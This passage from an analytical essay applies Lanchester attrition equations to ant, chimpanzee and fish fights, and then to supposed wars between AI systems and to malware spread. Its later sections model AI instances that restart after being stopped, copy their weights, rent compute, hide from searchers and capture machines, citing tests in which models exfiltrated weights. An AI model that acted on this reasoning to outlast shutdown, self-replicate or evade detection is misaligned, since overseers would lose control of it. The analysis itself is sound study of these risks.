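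Help from nestmates can also raise the exponent above 1. Suppose a fight would otherwise follow the linear law, but each member's effectiveness is proportional to its side's numbers raised to the power k. The ratio of losses, dA/dB, is then (b/a)·(B/A)^k, so n = 1 + k. If quadrupling a group doubles each member's effectiveness, k is ½ and n is 1.5. This advantage may level off in larger battles, since a termite with several nestmates beside it probably gains little from another hundred at the far side of the nest.

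*Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* (Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues, 2014) describes staged fights between two related ant species in Italy. *Lasius paralienus* is slightly larger and stronger in duels, while the invasive *Lasius neglectus* is more aggressive and gangs up on its opponents. The researchers never saw two *paralienus* attack the same enemy, and the largest fighting clusters had three *neglectus* around one *paralienus*. Johnson and MacKay similarly estimate that at most about three or four attackers can reach one victim in unarmed combat.

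Santarlasci and colleagues ran five fights at each of seven starting ratios. The average losses after five hours were as follows:

| Starting numbers, *paralienus* to *neglectus* | *Paralienus* lost | *Neglectus* lost | *Neglectus* lost per *paralienus* lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 10 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 5 to 11 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 to 12 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
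| 5 to 13 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 to 14 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 to 15 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Under the linear law, the last column should stay constant, and it nearly does in four of the first five rows. The square law, fitted to the even fights, instead predicts a value below 1 by the time 5 ants face 13. After those rows, the value drops steeply when *neglectus* gains only one or two more ants, which no single exponent can explain. Perhaps the additional ants let *neglectus* surround most of its opponents at once, since 15 ants are just enough to put three on each of five. With only five fights per row, the drop could also be due to chance, and the odd result at 5 to 10 suggests that chance had a large effect.

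Fights between equal numbers can also test the models. If effectiveness is constant, the side that does better at one against one should also do better at ten against ten. *Discovering Native Ant Species* (2024) reports fights between fire ants and several native species, with one, three, five or ten ants a side. One native species, *I. anceps*, did worse than the fire ants once each side had five or more. At ten against ten, nearly 75 per cent of the native ants died within 36 hours, compared with 15 per cent of the fire ants. Another, *M. chinense*, did better than the fire ants, and at ten against ten about 80 per cent of the fire ants died. Group size thus seems to alter effectiveness, and by different amounts in different species, so duels are a poor way to estimate a and b for a battle.

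### Open and obstructed ground

Franks and Partridge's idea about terrain has more direct support. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, tested it in simulated battles and then with live ants. According to a popular account by Lymbery and colleagues, the simulations used the strategy game *Age of Empires II* to set a small army of strong knights against growing numbers of weaker swordsmen. On an open map, the knights could defeat up to 50 swordsmen. On a map where water forced the swordsmen through narrow gaps, nine knights could defeat up to 70.

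These limits give a rough idea of how much the terrain changed the exponent. If nine knights break even with about 50 swordsmen on open ground and 70 on broken ground, and a knight's quality relative to a swordsman's stays the same, then (50/9) raised to the open-ground exponent equals (70/9) raised to the broken-ground exponent. The broken-ground exponent is therefore about 16 per cent lower. If n were 2 in the open, it would be about 1.7 among the obstacles. The game's designers didn't program Lanchester's laws into it, but they did choose how its soldiers move and fight, so the result shows that obstacles can lower the exponent but not how much they lower it in fights between animals.

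For the live battles, Lymbery and colleagues used Australian meat ants and the much smaller Argentine ants, which always lose one-on-one. Each plastic container held 20 meat ants and up to 200 Argentine ants. Some containers had bare floors, and others had narrow wooden strips as obstacles. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips, as Franks and Partridge's idea predicts.

The meat ants' deaths alone can't show that the exponent fell, because the strips might have slowed the whole fight by keeping the two sides apart. In that case, fewer Argentine ants would have died too. A lower exponent would change how many Argentine ants died for each meat ant that died, and how that ratio varied with the size of the Argentine force.

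A conference abstract, *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*, describes a similar comparison within one species, so differences between species in tactics or venom can't explain the results. The researchers staged fights in open arenas and in tunnels between fire ant colonies of equal total weight, some with many small workers and others with fewer large ones. Colonies of large workers lost more ants in the open than in tunnels, while deaths in colonies of small workers didn't differ significantly between the two.

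Lymbery and colleagues suggest that terrain may help explain where invasive ants succeed. These ants are usually small, live in very large colonies and do especially well on disturbed land, where people have often cleared away undergrowth and debris. Putting natural debris back might therefore help the larger native ants. But clearing land also changes food and temperature, and a colony can outcompete another by being better at finding food, without any fighting.

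### Who wins in the wild

Field studies rarely have death counts, because wild animals often retreat when they see that they are outnumbered. As with historical battles, the fights that do take place are therefore not a fair sample of the possible ones.

Wilson, Britton and Franks (2002) got around part of this problem by playing recorded calls of strangers to wild chimpanzees from hidden places. They measured how the chimpanzees' approach varied with the numbers on each side. Johnson and MacKay think the results follow the square law rather than the linear law. But Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons had already pointed out in 2003 that the experiment ruled out only the hypothesis that group size has no effect, because Wilson and colleagues did not compare the square law with models with a lower exponent. The experiment measured willingness to fight rather than deaths, and the two may follow different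 rules.

Johnson and MacKay have a further reason to expect the square law in chimpanzees' deadliest encounters. When roughly equal groups meet, they scream and charge but seldom kill. Deaths come mostly from raids, in which several chimpanzees find an isolated stranger and some bite and hit while another holds the victim down. The square law makes such attacks much safer for the attackers. Suppose one side outnumbers an equally skilled enemy by k to 1 and fights to the finish. Each member's chance of dying is 1/k under the linear law but

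1 − √(1 − 1/k²)

under the square law, or roughly 1/(2k²). At three to one, these chances are 1 in 3 and about 1 in 18. Low risk would help to explain why individuals join raids, but it doesn't identify the exponent, because attackers would also prefer to outnumber their victims under the linear law.

Černý and colleagues found no support for the square law among reef fish. They recorded 485 encounters in French Polynesia in which a fish or group of one species made another species move away. The two sides differed in number in 83 of these. They predicted the winner of each by multiplying body mass by group size for the linear law, and by the square of group size for the square law. The linear law was right 66 per cent of the time and the square law 49 per cent. Body mass alone was right 70 per cent of the time, and group size alone 23 per cent.

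This is weak evidence about n. In all but one of the 83 encounters, a single fish faced several others, so the data provide little evidence about larger groups. Body mass also did not predict which species dominated in one-on-one encounters, so it was a poor measure of a and b. Dusky farmerfish, which defend their territories fiercely, accounted for eight of the 11 encounters that body mass predicted correctly and the linear law did not. When Černý and colleagues left them out, the linear law did best.

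Larger groups of wild animals usually have an advantage in fights. Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, reviewed 33 studies of conflicts between groups of wild animals. Larger groups won more often in 25 of them, and seven found no effect. The advantage was somewhat more common in fights over territory than over food. These results don't determine the exponent on group size in Lanchester's laws, because larger groups would win more often with any exponent above zero. A group's composition also matters. Green, Thompson and Cant (2022), in *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success*, analysed 19 years of fights between groups of banded mongooses and found that the best predictors of victory were the number of males and the age of the oldest male, possibly because older males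 have more experience of fighting.

Smaller groups won more often in only one study in the review, which was of vervet monkeys. Gareta García and colleagues studied the species in South Africa and found that larger groups were more spread out. The smallest of three groups was usually 20 to 50 metres across, while the largest was most often more than 100. In contests among four groups, the group less spread out than its rival was more likely to win.

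They then built a model of how spreading out could cancel an advantage in numbers. A fruit tree can feed only so many monkeys, so a group that outgrows one tree has to divide among several. Its members then have to travel further to join a fight, and each gets a smaller share of the food if they win. Each monkey's chance of joining is proportional to its expected gain minus the effort of getting there. As the group grows, the number of monkeys that join rises at first and then falls.

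The model assumes that all members share the food equally, including those that stayed out of the fight. If only the fighters ate, larger groups would have less trouble getting their members to join. The field data cover only four groups, so some other difference between them could explain who won. Gareta García and colleagues present the model as an illustration of a mechanism, not as a tested explanation.

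In an attrition model, A should be the number of monkeys that reach the fight, not the size of the group. If 18 of the 20 monkeys in one group arrive but only 16 of the 40 in another, the smaller group has the advantage under both the square law and the linear law. An exponent estimated from total group size could then be negative even if every extra fighter helped. The difference between total number and number fighting would also matter for AI instances that have to agree on a plan before they attack together.

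### Features that changed the exponent

The dish experiments give little support to an exponent of 2, even though several insects can attack one in an open dish. Contact fighting seems to explain much of the shortfall. Only a few attackers fit around a victim, and the two sides have to meet before any insect dies, so losses depend partly on a side's own numbers. Attackers that help each other push the exponent back above 1, as the termites' attackers apparently did.

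The evidence is strongest for obstacles affecting how much numbers matter, because researchers changed the terrain while keeping the fighters the same. Obstacles should lower n when they prevent a larger force from surrounding a smaller one. Difficulty coordinating has a less certain effect, and it reduces how many units arrive rather than how much each one adds once there.

Most of these fights involved a few dozen animals at most, and Johnson and MacKay suspect that the same ratio of forces can have different effects at larger scales. A lone victim facing three attackers has no allies to help block them, but a hundred defenders facing three hundred attackers can form a line or fight back to back, so that most of the attackers have to wait. If so, the exponent would be highest in small ambushes and fall as the forces grew, unless the larger side got around the line.

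## Replacement, copying and capture of units

Unlike a dead ant, an AI instance that has been stopped can be restarted a minute later. An instance needs a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that define the model), chips to run on, and continued access to those chips, which may depend on a password, a paid bill and a supply of electricity. An attack that only interrupts the program removes none of these, so the operator loses some unsaved work and starts another copy.

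Model weights are unlikely to be scarce. They are files, and a side that stores them in several places keeps its model until an enemy finds every copy. Chips are expensive and slow to replace, so usable hardware matters more in a long conflict. A side can lose access to its hardware without any physical damage, for example if a cloud company closes its account.

Restarts affect how a modeller should measure effectiveness. If an instance interrupts ten enemy instances a day and nine of them restart within minutes, its effectiveness is close to one a day, not ten. Whether an interruption counts as a loss also depends on the length of the conflict. An instance that takes two hours to restart is out of action for the rest of a one-hour fight, but a data centre that takes six months to repair can return to use during a war of several years.

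Once a side's hardware is full, it has to build, buy, rent or seize more before it can enlarge its force by copying. AI agents can do some of this themselves. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, the best models could rent computing power and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. Models have become much more capable since then, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

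### Growth at a constant rate

Suppose each side spends its income on hardware and grows by a fixed fraction g per day. The square law becomes

dA/dt = g·A − b·B

dB/dt = g·B − a·A

The quantity a·A² − b·B² is no longer constant. It grows in size at the rate 2g but keeps its sign, so the same side still wins, and at the same time as it would without growth. In the earlier battle of 2,000 A units against 1,000 B units, with a at 0.01 and b at 0.03 a day, A wins after 76 days whether neither side grows or both grow by 1 per cent a day. It has 1,000 units left without growth and about 2,139 with it.

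Unequal growth can change the winner. If A grows at rate g and B at rate h, let d be half the difference, (h − g)/2. A then wins if

a·A₀ > (d + √(d² + a·b))·B₀

In the same battle, A needs at least 1.73 times B's numbers to win when the growth rates are equal. If B grows 2 percentage points a day faster, A needs three times B's numbers, so A loses despite its two-to-one lead. But if both sides are ten times as effective, the same difference in growth raises the requirement only to 1.83, and A still wins. Faster growth helps most when the fighting is slow, because the extra units have more time to accumulate.

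### Production against starting numbers

Hardware may also arrive in fixed amounts, for example from a factory with a steady output. If A receives P units a day and B receives Q,

dA/dt = P − b·B

dB/dt = Q − a·A

To find the winner, multiply the first equation by √a and the second by √b, and subtract. The difference D = √a·A − √b·B then follows

dD/dt = √(ab)·D + √a·P − √b·Q

Whether D eventually rises or falls without limit depends on the sign of the right-hand side at the start. A wins if

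√a·A₀ + P/√b > √b·B₀ + Q/√a

This is the ordinary square law with one change. Each side's starting numbers now include 1/√(ab) days of production.

Suppose A starts with 1,000 units and receives ten a day, while B starts with 2,000 equally effective units and receives five a day. If each unit removes 0.1 enemies a day, the winner is the side with the larger sum of starting units and ten days' production. A's total is 1,100 and B's is 2,050, so B wins. If each unit removes 0.001 enemies a day, the sum includes 1,000 days' production. A's total is then 11,000 and B's is 7,000, so A wins. The winner changes when each unit removes 0.005 enemies a day.

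In the slow war, A overtakes B after about 223 days. B's force keeps growing until about day 549, when it has some 3,070 units, so B's commander might not realise during that time that B is losing. B runs out of units on about day 1,459.

Once the model includes supply, the absolute values of a and b help determine who wins, whereas before they affected only how long a fight lasted. This makes a conflict between AI systems harder to predict, because a forecaster has to estimate how fast the two sides would wear each other down as well as which has the better instances.

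Philip Morse and George Kimball, who worked on antisubmarine warfare for the US Navy, studied equations like these in the 1940s and added a loss rate, e, that depends on a side's own numbers, to represent wear and accidents. When both sides' units are equal and e is smaller than a, A's total strength in their model is A₀ + P/(a − e). In one of their examples, the eventual winner starts with half as many units as its opponent but has three times the production. Its force shrinks for the first third of the war and remains outnumbered for more than half of it. Morse and Kimball called the model a sweeping simplification and did not expect it to match real wars closely.

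They also let each side divide its forces between fighting the enemy and attacking its production. In their solution, a side facing a larger enemy should put more of its force into the fighting, and a side with a larger force can send more against production. The best division depends only weakly on which side produces more. Their formulas give absurd results when the forces are very unequal.

McCartney's *Battling with Lanchester's equations in the classroom* (2022) treats a war as a series of separate battles, with fixed reinforcements after each one. The reinforcements shift the line that separates winning positions from losing ones, but a side that loses its whole force in the first battle gets none. A commander on the losing side of the line can cross it by adding a single extra reserve, which can be smaller if it arrives earlier. In the slow war above, B could avoid defeat with slightly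 more than 4,000 extra units on the first day, but would need almost 11,000 after 1,000 days.

Supply also makes the formulas easier to misuse. In *Theoretical analysis of the general linear model for Lanchester-type combat*, Taylor (1982) found that both sides' calculated numbers, not only the loser's, can become negative if the calculation runs past the end of the fight.

### Restarting on surviving hardware

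Neither kind of supply describes restarts well, because a side can restart only as many instances as it has idle machines. A 1999 model by Bellany comes closer. The lecture notes *War Duration* explain that Bellany gave each side a ceiling and made its rate of resupply proportional to the gap between that ceiling and its current force. If A has room for K instances and B has room for L,

dA/dt = r·(K − A) − b·B

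dB/dt = s·(L − B) − a·A

where r and s are the fractions of idle machines that A and B bring back into use each day.

The war settles into a stable stalemate if r·s is greater than a·b, r·K is greater than b·L, and s·L is greater than a·K. The second and third conditions mean that each side, starting from nothing, can restart instances faster than a full-strength enemy can stop them.

Suppose side A can run up to 2,000 instances and side B up to 1,000. Each instance stops 0.01 enemy instances a day, and each side restarts 5 per cent of its idle machines a day. The numbers settle at 1,875 running instances for A and 625 for B. Under the plain square law, A would have eliminated B. With restarts, A has to reduce B's restart rate below 2 per cent a day to eliminate it. A side with a tenth of the capacity of an equally skilled opponent can survive if its restart rate is more than ten times the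 opponent's effectiveness. The restart rate it needs therefore rises in proportion to its disadvantage in capacity, not the square of that disadvantage.

Bellany thought that resupply explained why the major wars of the twentieth century lasted longer than at least one side expected. He thought the Falklands war of 1982 may have been short because distance limited resupply. He also argued that a side in a stalemate can safely divert some effort from the front to attacking the enemy's supply system, which may break the stalemate. *War Duration* points out that another reader might not have drawn these conclusions from the same pair of equations. The equations show that resupply can cause a stalemate, but many other things can too.

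McCartney gets the same outcome when reinforcements shrink as the surviving force grows. The two sides keep replacing their losses and neither wins, unless the balance point lies where one of them would lose its whole force in a single battle. *Modeling the Effects of Cyber Operations on Kinetic Battles* (Yildiz, 2014) presents a related model in which cyber attacks during conventional war reduce units' effectiveness, without destroying them, until someone restores the damaged systems.

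Morse and Kimball compared attacks on repair with attacks on production for German submarines, which spent about two months at sea in the Atlantic and then returned to French ports for repairs. Starting with 100 submarines at sea and 50 in port, they calculated that bombing the factories until net production fell to zero would have little effect on the number at sea in the short term. Cutting repair capacity to a quarter would reduce that number noticeably within a few months, even with the factories intact. They assumed a single attack with no later recovery or adaptation, and they advised caution about the result. The same reasoning suggests that blocking an opponent's deliveries of new chips would take a long time to affect a war between AI systems, while preventing stopped instances from restarting would affect it quickly.

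### Recruitment in response to attack

Attacks can also increase the enemy's supply of units. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, modelled arms races in which each side builds up its forces in response to the other's and cuts them back as they become a burden. *When Lanchester met Richardson, the outcome was stalemate* (MacKay, 2015) combines this model with Lanchester's and Deitchman's equations to study insurgencies. A government's forces kill rebels but also antagonise people, who then join the rebellion.

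The result depends on how easily the government can find its targets. *When Lanchester met Richardson* (MacKay, 2018) shows that under the square law a government that causes little antagonism wins, while high antagonism can produce a stalemate. With Deitchman's equations for hidden rebels, both low and high antagonism lead to a stalemate, because the rebels' losses fall as their numbers shrink, until recruitment can make up for those losses.

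The same thing happens to hidden AI instances with a small but steady supply of new hardware. Suppose B starts five hidden instances a day, and A has 1,000 instances searching for them, each with a 0.0001 chance per day of finding and removing any given hidden instance. A hidden instance then survives for ten days on average, and about 50 are running at any time. If A doubles its searchers, about 25 remain. Adding searchers never reduces the number to zero, so A has to cut off the supply or find a better way to search.

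### When losses join the enemy

An attacker that gains control of a machine can capture it by erasing the defender's model and running its own. Each capture removes a unit from the defender's side and adds one to the attacker's, whereas destroying the machine would only remove one from the defender's.

The following result is a new derivation from Bracken's general equations, not a published model. Assume that every lost unit changes sides and at once fights as well as the captor's own. With aimed fire,

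dA/dt = a·A − b·B

dB/dt = b·B − a·A

The total, A + B, stays constant. A gains units whenever a·A is greater than b·B, and each gain widens the difference, so the side that is ahead on this measure captures everything. With Bracken's exponents,

dA/dt = a·A^p·B^q − b·B^p·A^q = A^q·B^q·(a·A^(p−q) − b·B^(p−q))

The sign of the last bracket determines which side is gaining. Since n = 1 + p − q, unit numbers in that bracket are raised to the power n − 1, instead of n as in an ordinary fight.

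Destruction and capture have different break-even points. Two forces that destroy each other's units break even when both lose the same fraction of their strength per day, so each loss matters less to the larger force. If they capture units instead, they break even when each takes the same number per day from the other. A side's size still affects how many units it captures, but it no longer makes each loss matter less.

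| How losses occur | A wins if units are lost for good | A wins if units change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed fire (n = 2) | a·A² > b·B² | a·A > b·B |
| Pairwise contact or area fire (n = 1) | a·A > b·B | a > b |
| A side's own exposure (n = 0) | Depends on when each side gives up | Neither wins, and A/B settles at a/b |

Capture reverses the result of the two-to-one battle. With the same rates as before, a·A starts at 20 a day and b·B at 30, so B wins, capturing all 2,000 of A's units in about 55 days and ending with 3,000. To win, A would have needed to start with more than three quarters of all the units.

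Under pairwise contact, the starting shares don't affect which side wins. Suppose B holds 1 per cent of the machines and is 10 per cent better at capturing them. If A's capture rate a, multiplied by the total number of machines, is 0.1 a day, the ratio of B's machines to A's grows by about 1 per cent a day. B reaches 99 per cent after about 919 days. If it had started with 10 per cent, it would have needed about 679 days. A large initial share only delays defeat by a better side, though its owner could use that time to improve its defences and so change which side is better.

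Some attacks will destroy machines and others will capture them. Suppose both sides use aimed fire, and a fraction c of the units each side loses are captured and join the other side. Captures then act like growth, with A growing at the rate c·a and B at c·b, and the formula for unequal growth gives the winner. In the two-to-one battle, A wins if fewer than a quarter of the losses are captures, and B wins if more are.

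*Extension of the Lanchester combat model to the Russian invasion of Ukraine* describes work by Glavosits and Gergely Röst that adds captured weapons to the square law and fits the model to documented losses. They find a new constant quantity that generalises a·A² − b·B² but is much more complicated. Military experts they cite say captured Russian weapons were vital to Ukraine's victories at Kharkiv and Lyman.

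### Captured units that don't fight

A captured tank needs a crew, ammunition and spare parts. A captured server may be closer to a full replacement, since the captor can load the same model it runs elsewhere. But the machine may be too small for that model, its owner may disconnect it, and the captor may have to use other instances to keep control of it. The derivation above omits all these factors.

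Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress (2011), in *When do armed revolts succeed*, model a conflict in which captured territory adds nothing to the captor's attacking strength. Each person in the country supports one of two sides, A or B. Each side gains the area the other loses, at a rate proportional to the sizes of both the attacking and defending forces. Only forces in friendly areas attack, because those in hostile areas are busy controlling the population.

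As with pairwise capture, the final result doesn't depend on the initial sizes of the two forces, provided that each starts with some friendly territory. It depends on popular support and on how well each side fights in friendly and hostile areas. Let S be the fraction of people who support A, and let k be the rate at which B retakes areas friendly to it, divided by the rate at which A conquers them. A wins outright if

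k·(1 − S) < S

If 40 per cent of people support A, k has to be below two thirds, so A must be more than 1.5 times as good at conquering hostile areas as B is at retaking them. An equivalent condition applies to B. If neither side meets its condition, both survive. If each is also much better at fighting in friendly areas, it ends up holding mainly those areas.

A side that is good at recovering friendly areas can therefore avoid defeat, but to win it must succeed in hostile ones. Atkinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about foreign air support that suffers no losses. If the aircraft help A only in areas that support A, A can't lose, but the aircraft don't help it win the rest of the country.

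These stalemates depend on people keeping their loyalties under occupation. If people instead drift towards whichever side controls more territory, Atkinson and colleagues find that no stalemate is stable and one side eventually takes everything. For captured chips, the relevant loyalties are those of the people who own, power and repair them. A captor that can run a data centre without their cooperation is closer to the model of full capture, while one that depends on them may hold a lot of hardware but be able to use little of it.

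## Cyber conflict between compromised and defended machines

Malware often spreads by copying itself between computers, so each infected machine can attack others. Researchers model this spread with equations developed for infectious disease. Some researchers have combined these equations with Lanchester's to describe opposing forces that fight while malware spreads through their computers.

### The epidemic model

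The standard epidemic model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927, divides a population into three groups. Schramm and Dimitrov (2012), in *Differential Equation Models for Sharp Threshold Dynamics*, apply it to computers. Susceptible machines (S) can catch the malware, infected machines (I) can pass it on, and recovered machines (R) have a software patch that makes them immune. In its simplest form, the model is

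dS/dt = −k·S·I

dI/dt = k·S·I − r·I

dR/dt = r·I

where k is the spread rate and r is the fraction of infected machines that administrators patch each day.

The outbreak grows as long as k·S is greater than r. The initial value of k·S/r is the reproduction number, the average number of machines that the first infected machine infects. Suppose a network has 10,000 machines, an infected machine initially infects one other every five days, and administrators patch a tenth of the infected machines each day. The reproduction number is 2, and the malware eventually reaches about 80 per cent of the network. If the administrators patch more than a fifth of them each day, the outbreak dies out. *Cyber Power Through Propagation Control* adds groups for machines in which the malware is still dormant and for machines in quarantine, but the outbreak still grows only if the reproduction number is above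 one.

The term k·S·I has the same form as losses under area fire, except that a machine lost to malware joins the attackers.

Patching can't begin until somebody notices the malware. Schramm and Dimitrov model detection by having administrators monitor a few machines as sentinels. Suppose 1 per cent of machines are sentinels, each infected sentinel has a 50 per cent chance of raising the alarm in each round, and the number of infected machines doubles every round. Starting from one infected machine, an alarm becomes more likely than not in the round when 64 are infected. With ten times as many sentinels, this happens when eight are infected.

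### Malware inside a fighting force

Schramm and Gaver (2013), in *Lanchester for Cyber*, combine the epidemic model with the square law. In their model, malware doesn't destroy anything, but an infected unit fights less well. Let A be the force with the infection, so that A = S + I + R. A healthy A unit has an effectiveness of a, and an infected one has a lower effectiveness, a′. As Yildiz sets out the equations, in the present notation,

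dB/dt = −a·(S + R) − a′·I

dS/dt = −k·S·I − r·S·R − b·B·S/A

dI/dt = k·S·I − r·I·R − b·B·I/A

dR/dt = r·S·R + r·I·R − b·B·R/A

The patch now also spreads by contact, at a rate r for each pair of one patched and one unpatched unit. Enemy fire falls on the three groups in proportion to their sizes.

Adding the last three equations gives dA/dt = −b·B, the ordinary square-law equation, because infection and patching only move units between groups. Malware therefore lowers A's average effectiveness, but A's strength still depends on the square of its numbers. In the earlier battle of 2,000 A units against 1,000 better B units, A is stronger by 4 to 3. If infected units can't fight at all, A loses when the infected share of its force stays above a quarter.

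The infected share grows when k·S is greater than r·R. If at least one unit starts with the patch, the patched share always grows, because patched units never catch the malware again. The infection is therefore temporary, and it matters only if it peaks while the two sides are still fighting.

Schramm and Gaver derive a rule for when a modeller has to represent the spread through the network explicitly. The need depends on how fast the malware spreads compared with the fighting. The battle above lasts 76 days if each A unit removes 0.01 enemies a day. Malware that starts on one machine and doubles every hour would infect the whole force on the first day, so the modeller can treat it as a single drop in effectiveness. If it doubled once a month, it would reach only a handful of machines, and the modeller could ignore it. If it doubled every week, it would reach about half the force by the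 end, and the way it spread would affect the result.

Schramm and Gaver also divide the force by physical position and by network connections, using a front and a rear echelon as their example. In this model, a headquarters far from the fighting can catch the malware and pass it to units at the front.

### Sudden failures and repairs

Yildiz works out the case of a sudden failure, building on an earlier model of Schramm's. A cyber attack cuts A's effectiveness from a to a′ when A has A₁ units left, and A repairs the damage when it has A₂ left. A still wins if

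a·A₀² − b·B₀² > (a − a′)·(A₁² − A₂²)

In Yildiz's example, both sides start with 1,000 units, a is 0.5, b is 0.3, and the attack reduces a to 0.05. Without the attack, A wins with 632 units left. If the attack comes at the very start, A still wins as long as it restores its systems before it falls to about 745 units. If B delays the attack until A is down to 667 units, B has only 272 left, and A wins even if it never recovers. In one of Yildiz's simulations, a failure that lasted 30 per cent longer changed the winner.

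Yildiz also asks whether a force in this position should repair its network or bring in reinforcements that fight at the lower effectiveness. For a fight to the finish, he recommends reinforcements if the square of their number, divided by A₂², is greater than a/a′ − 1. This rule underrates them, because it squares the new units separately, as if they fought on their own. If they join the existing force, the condition is

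(1 + new units/A₂)² > a/a′

A repair is better than reinforcements equal to 10 per cent of the force if it raises effectiveness by more than 1 per cent under Yildiz's rule, or by more than 21 per cent under the corrected rule. After a tenfold drop in effectiveness, repair is still usually better, because reinforcements would have to be more than twice the size of the remaining force to match it.

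His later models let both sides infect each other. In *Malware Epidemic Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model*, Draeger and Öttl (2018) extend these models with Bracken's exponents p and q and separate patching rates for healthy and infected units. They chose the parameters at random within set ranges and ran 7,150 simulations for each class of scenario.

Malware reversed the outcome of the battle in a significant fraction of the simulations, most often when only one side could use it. When both sides used malware, it tended to reduce the stronger side's advantage. Malware had little time to spread in short battles. The most aggressive malware was not always best for the attacker, and immediate patching was not always best for the defender. Timing probably explains both results, since fast malware may peak before the battle begins, and an early patch may delay the peak until the battle is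 under way.

These findings show what can happen, but the fractions mean little. Draeger and Öttl drew p and q uniformly from 0 to 3, so n ranged from −2 to 4. In about 22 per cent of cases n was negative, which would make a larger force weaker. They also raised the healthy, infected and patched parts of a force to these powers separately. With the square law's exponents, a force that contains all three kinds of unit loses units three times as fast as one that contains only healthy units, even if the infection does no harm. Some of the reversals may come from this way of counting.

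### Defenders that spread like worms

In Schramm and Gaver's model, patched units permanently cure the infected units they meet. *A Stochastic Model of Active Cyber Defense Dynamics* (Xu, Lu and Li, 2013) describes a defender whose software also spreads from machine to machine and removes the attacker's, but the attacker can recapture those machines. Each machine belongs to one side or the other, and its chance of switching sides depends on how many of its neighbours each side controls.

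Let x be the share of machines that the defender holds. If every machine can reach every other, the defender retakes captured machines at a rate f(x) and the attacker takes defended ones at a rate 1 − f(x), so

dx/dt = f(x)·(1 − x) − (1 − f(x))·x = f(x) − x

The defender gains whenever f(x) is greater than x. If f(x) is less than x for small shares and greater for large ones, the defender takes the whole network when it starts above a threshold share and loses everything when it starts below it. If f(x) is greater than x at every share between 0 and 1, the defender wins from almost any start. In Xu and colleagues' simulations with 2,000 machines, a superior defender that started with 2 per cent of them took them all, and an inferior defender that started with 98 per cent lost them all.

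The following curve, which is not from their paper, connects these results to the numbers exponent. Treat the defender as side A and suppose that

f(x) = a·xⁿ / (a·xⁿ + b·(1 − x)ⁿ)

The defender then gains whenever a·x^(n−1) is greater than b·(1 − x)^(n−1). This is also the condition for winning in Bracken's equations when lost units change sides. With n = 2 and equal skill, the threshold is half the machines. If the defender is three times as skilled, the threshold is a quarter. With n = 1 there is no threshold, and the more skilled side wins from any initial share. The initial share therefore decides the outcome when several machines must act together to take another and neither side is far more skilled, but relative skill decides it when one machine can take another alone.

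In a network made up of clusters, there may be no overall winner, because two clusters can end up on opposite sides and stay there. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent and every machine has at least 80 per cent of its links within its own cluster. Xu and colleagues' condition then guarantees that a side takes over any cluster in which it starts with more than 62.5 per cent of the machines.

Well-connected machines matter more than others. In the random networks that Xu and colleagues analyse, the share of all links that belong to the defender's machines has to exceed the threshold. Suppose the number of machines with a given number of links is inversely proportional to the square of that number, and the best-connected machine has 60 times as many links as the worst-connected. Half of all links then belong to the best-connected 11 per cent of machines. A defender holding only these would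 be evenly matched with an attacker holding the other 89 per cent, so counting machines or chips could be very misleading.

Ordinary antivirus software, which cleans each machine separately, is at a disadvantage in a well-connected network. In one simulated network, machines have 40 links on average. Under the usual condition for an epidemic to die out, the chance of cleaning an infected machine in each period must be about 40 times the chance that it infects a given neighbour. This disadvantage disappears when the defence spreads over the same links as the attack.

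Xu and colleagues did not estimate f from data. They also assume that no defender ever repairs the flaw that let the attacker in.

### Worms and botnets in practice

A contest between two real worms was less symmetrical than this. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows. A second worm, Welchia, soon spread through the same flaw, tried to delete Blaster and then tried to install Microsoft's patch. Xu and colleagues cite this as a case in which active defence has already happened in some sense. Where the patch worked, neither worm could infect the machine again. Welchia also generated so much traffic searching for new machines that it disrupted the networks it was meant to clean.

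The Mirai malware, which took over cameras, routers and other small devices in 2016, shut down rival malware on the devices it entered and closed the remote-login services through which rivals might follow. After its author published the code, other people released competing versions. Restarting a device erased Mirai from its memory, but the next version to find the device could infect it unless the owner had also changed the password.

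The programs mostly race for unoccupied machines and seldom attack each other directly. Suppose two botnets, or networks of captured machines, hold A and B devices, and each of their devices finds and captures a given free device at rates a and b respectively. If both botnets lose the same fraction of their devices to restarts, the ratio A/B grows whenever a is greater than b, whatever the starting numbers. As with pairwise capture, a larger initial share only delays defeat by a faster rival. Neither contest measures n, because the programs differed in skill as well as in numbers.

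### Intruders and detectors

Not all attackers spread as widely as they can. Some try to stay hidden in one network until they reach something valuable. Spey and Rogozinski (2024), in *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, simulate this kind of conflict for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Each side sends teams into the other's network to collect points at valuable locations, disable defensive tools or neutralise the enemy's cyber weapons. In every period, each defensive tool has a chance of detecting an intruder. If a tool's chance is d and there are m equally good tools, the intruder escapes notice with probability

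(1 − d)^m

When the same tools keep checking at the same rate, an intrusion is most likely to be detected in the first period, and longer intrusions are progressively rarer. Spey and Rogozinski compared this prediction with 1,245 intrusions from a public database of security incidents, whose durations were given in days, weeks, months or years. They fitted the predicted curve separately to each of these four groups, and R² was between 0.79 and 0.95.

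This supports the shape of the curve within each group but not a single typical detection rate. The curve for intrusions recorded in days implies that 75 per cent of them survive each further day. At that rate, about one in 5,600 would last a month, yet three quarters of the records are in months or years. Either intruders and defenders vary enormously from case to case, or the people who submitted the records measured very different things. The database also omits undetected intrusions.

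Spey and Rogozinski conclude that a successful intruder must be several orders of magnitude better at hiding than the defender at detecting. For an intruder to last two years on average against daily checks, each of 100 tools must have only about a 1 in 44,000 chance of detecting it per day. But this figure depends on the frequency of checks in the model. With hourly checks, the chance per check would be smaller still, even with no change in either side.

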